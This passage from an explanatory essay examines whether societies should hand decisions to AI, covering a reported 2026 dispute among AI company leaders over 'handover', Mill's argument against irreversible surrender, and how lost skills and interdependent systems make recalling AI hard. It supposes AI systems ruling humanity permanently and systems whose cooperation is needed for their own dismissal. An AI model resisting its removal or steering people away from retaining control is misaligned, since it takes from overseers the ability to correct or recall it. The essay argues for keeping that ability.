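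He rejects the view that only outcomes matter, since it might justify cruelty to witnesses if that produced more accurate verdicts. He also rejects the view that only procedure matters, since it might justify a respectful process that clearly led to terrible decisions. This leaves a trade-off between outcomes and procedure, with no fixed answer. If people reject an AI-run health service to preserve their influence over hospitals, a patient whom the service would have cured has a strong complaint against them.

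Better outcomes are most convincing as a reason to hand decisions to machines when people agree on a goal and can check whether a system achieves it, as with reducing road deaths. This reason is much weaker for decisions about society's direction, because people disagree about which outcomes are good, and a system that settled the disagreement for them would be choosing their goals as well as pursuing them.

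According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI may not be good. In a 2023 reply, Vacek suggested that people should have limited but considerable control over AI systems. Nyholm's distinction would matter a great deal if AI systems had interests of their own. But a society that decides its own taxes and laws exercises something closer to self-control, so his argument gives it little reason to give up those decisions.

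Some people accept a future that humans don't direct because they expect it to happen anyway, but that prediction can't show that they have consented to it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a big AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation that machines will replace people as the driving force in society a "silent consensus". He said in a lecture that people share it because they think the change is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

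Others welcome handing control to machines. The blogger Scott Alexander, as Teslo reads him, would prefer to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis goes much further and suggests that humanity's purpose might be to create its own successors. She compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

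Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could tell that such an AI was benevolent, or at what point most of humanity would have agreed to its rule. People would have to judge whether the AI met Alexander's demanding condition before handing over control, and if they were wrong, they could no longer correct the mistake. Good expected outcomes are therefore a better argument for handing over a decision that people can take back than for handing one over permanently.

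### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly about these ideas in November 2026. On 25 November, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. They said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it.

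Mills connected this with earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. In a 2024 essay he suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps on principles derived from human values. Mills also noted Amodei's view that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

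Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said earlier that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

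Amodei replied to the Axios report the day it appeared, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. Defenders of autocracy have long claimed that it makes faster or better decisions than democracy. Amodei doubted this, but said that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI.

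He accused Axios and others of confusing government by AI with AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought that automating such tasks would save many lives, but that people might need to limit it where AI was building its own successors or eliminating jobs too fast. He also said that rival companies automate tasks much as Anthropic does, and that some of their leaders repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

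The report and the denial could both be largely accurate, since some employees may hold a view that their chief executive rejects. Commentators disagreed about Amodei's own position. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders made it reasonable to infer that he supports a handover.

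Mowshowitz also argued that opposing a handover is not a plan for avoiding one, and that most AI companies lack such a plan. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If one company adopted such a limit and the others did not, that would be a substantial difference between them.

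Amodei's distinction works well for clear cases. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't govern anyone. The system that drafts a town's budgets is harder to classify. The council didn't ask it to govern, but by drafting the budgets it came to decide which services the town could have. An economy in which AI systems decide who gets what is also much closer to government than to driving a car. Amodei acknowledges countless hard cases, and says that governments, companies and individuals will settle them in different ways. That leaves open how many tasks machines can take over before they are governing in practice.

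### Can people give up control for good?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should generally be free to make choices that harm only themselves. He made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, reasoning that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, and this choice would end it.

The argument applies to a vote to hand a society over to AI permanently. The main reason to respect the vote is that people should decide where their society goes, but after this vote they could never do so again. A ten-year contract that ended unless voters renewed it would not have this problem.

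Societies make other irreversible choices. A country that floods a valley to build a reservoir will never get its villages back, but its people can still decide what to do next. Mill's argument applies only when people give up the ability to decide. It is also weaker against a partial handover, because someone who sells himself into slavery gives up nearly everything, while people who let AI run their monetary policy for ever could still choose their schools and laws.

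A society also differs from Mill's example because it contains many people. If 60% vote for a permanent handover, the other 40% lose a say that they never agreed to give up. People who lose an ordinary election also have to live with the result, but they can campaign to reverse it at the next one. A majority's right to govern depends partly on the minority having that chance, so it is hard to see how the majority could have a right to take it away.

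Even a unanimous vote would leave out people who haven't been born. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and suggested that laws and constitutions should expire after that time. Madison replied that later generations can benefit from what earlier ones build, so it may be fair to leave them some of the debts, and that government would be unstable if its laws kept expiring.

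Madison's objections are good, and every generation inherits institutions it didn't choose, but it can usually change them. Germany's constitution prohibits amendments that would abolish democracy, which binds later generations while preserving their ability to choose a government. A permanent handover to AI would bind them by removing that ability.

People born into a peaceful and prosperous society run by AI might be grateful for the handover, as its defenders could argue. A handover they could cancel would serve them just as well as a permanent one, and would also protect those who were not grateful. People might cancel it for bad reasons, just as politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election, which is partly why governments make central banks independent. That is a reason to make cancelling slow, for example by requiring two votes several years apart, but not a good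 reason to make it impossible.

### Why a legal right of recall may be empty

A town could write all this into its charter and still be unable to take control back because of the three obstacles Boudreaux described to RAND: the systems' agreement, lost skills and the cost of removal.

Even after the council votes to dismiss the AI systems, somebody or something has to agree to carry out the order. If those systems handle the town's payments, records and network access, they would have to help dismiss themselves. Obedient systems would do so, but the other obstacles would remain.

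Skills can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. Suppose the town has 12 engineers who can run its waterworks by hand, and needs at least 8. After an AI system takes over, two of them retire at the end of each year and the town doesn't replace them. The number left after three years is

12 − (2 × 3) = 6.

The council still has the right to cancel the contract on ninety days' notice, but using it would now leave the town without safe water. If it takes three years to train an engineer, ninety days is far too short. The town could pay to keep enough engineers, as it pays for firefighters who spend much of their time waiting. But cutting them would look like an obvious saving in every budget, especially one drafted by a system that minimises costs.

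Removal also gets more complicated as systems come to depend on one another. If ten systems all exchange information, there are

(10 × 9) / 2 = 45

connections between them, and taking out one system breaks nine. The town may be able to replace any one system and still be unable to replace them all.

Competition can make the decision even harder to reverse. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from his lecture, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do almost everything, so that human involvement only slows it down. If its rivals worked the same way, the company could have the legal right to recall its systems but be unable to afford to do so alone.

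The Bank of England's position is different because Parliament could take back the decision on interest rates without waiting for someone to learn how to make it. Economists in universities, commercial banks and the Treasury already understand how to set rates, so the country would still have a way to do it, though it might be a worse one.

### Does the definition need a threshold?

Boudreaux told RAND that people might never notice a dramatic moment of loss, but that they would cross a threshold when AI had shaped all the options in front of them. Both can be true, as the waterworks example shows. The town loses the ability to run its own water supply at the end of the third year, when the number of engineers falls from 8 to 6. Two people retire that day, as in previous years, and nothing else seems to happen.

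A whole society has no equivalent of the eight engineers. No single delegated decision makes it lose control of its direction, but a society that governs itself still differs from one that doesn't, just as noon differs from midnight even though no exact minute separates day from night. A definition can describe the clear cases and allow for uncertain ones between them, and people can still say that a country is moving towards or away from governing itself.

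Rules need precise limits. The police need a number to enforce a speed limit, even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at one kilometre an hour above it. If a law required a public vote before AI took over "too much" of a ministry's work, somebody would have to decide how much was too much. The line would be somewhat arbitrary, and officials might try to stay just below it.

The threshold for action also has to come well before the point of loss. Because each engineer takes three years to train, the town would have to begin training replacements on the day the AI system took over, when all 12 engineers were still at work and nothing seemed wrong. If it waited until it was short of engineers, the replacements would be ready about three years too late.

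A council that asks only whether the next contract is a good idea may approve twenty in a row, each for good reasons, without noticing the problem. To find out whether the town could still reverse course, it would have to consider all twenty together. Boudreaux expects that losing control could feel like a convenience, or even a relief, so the council would have to do this even while things were going well.
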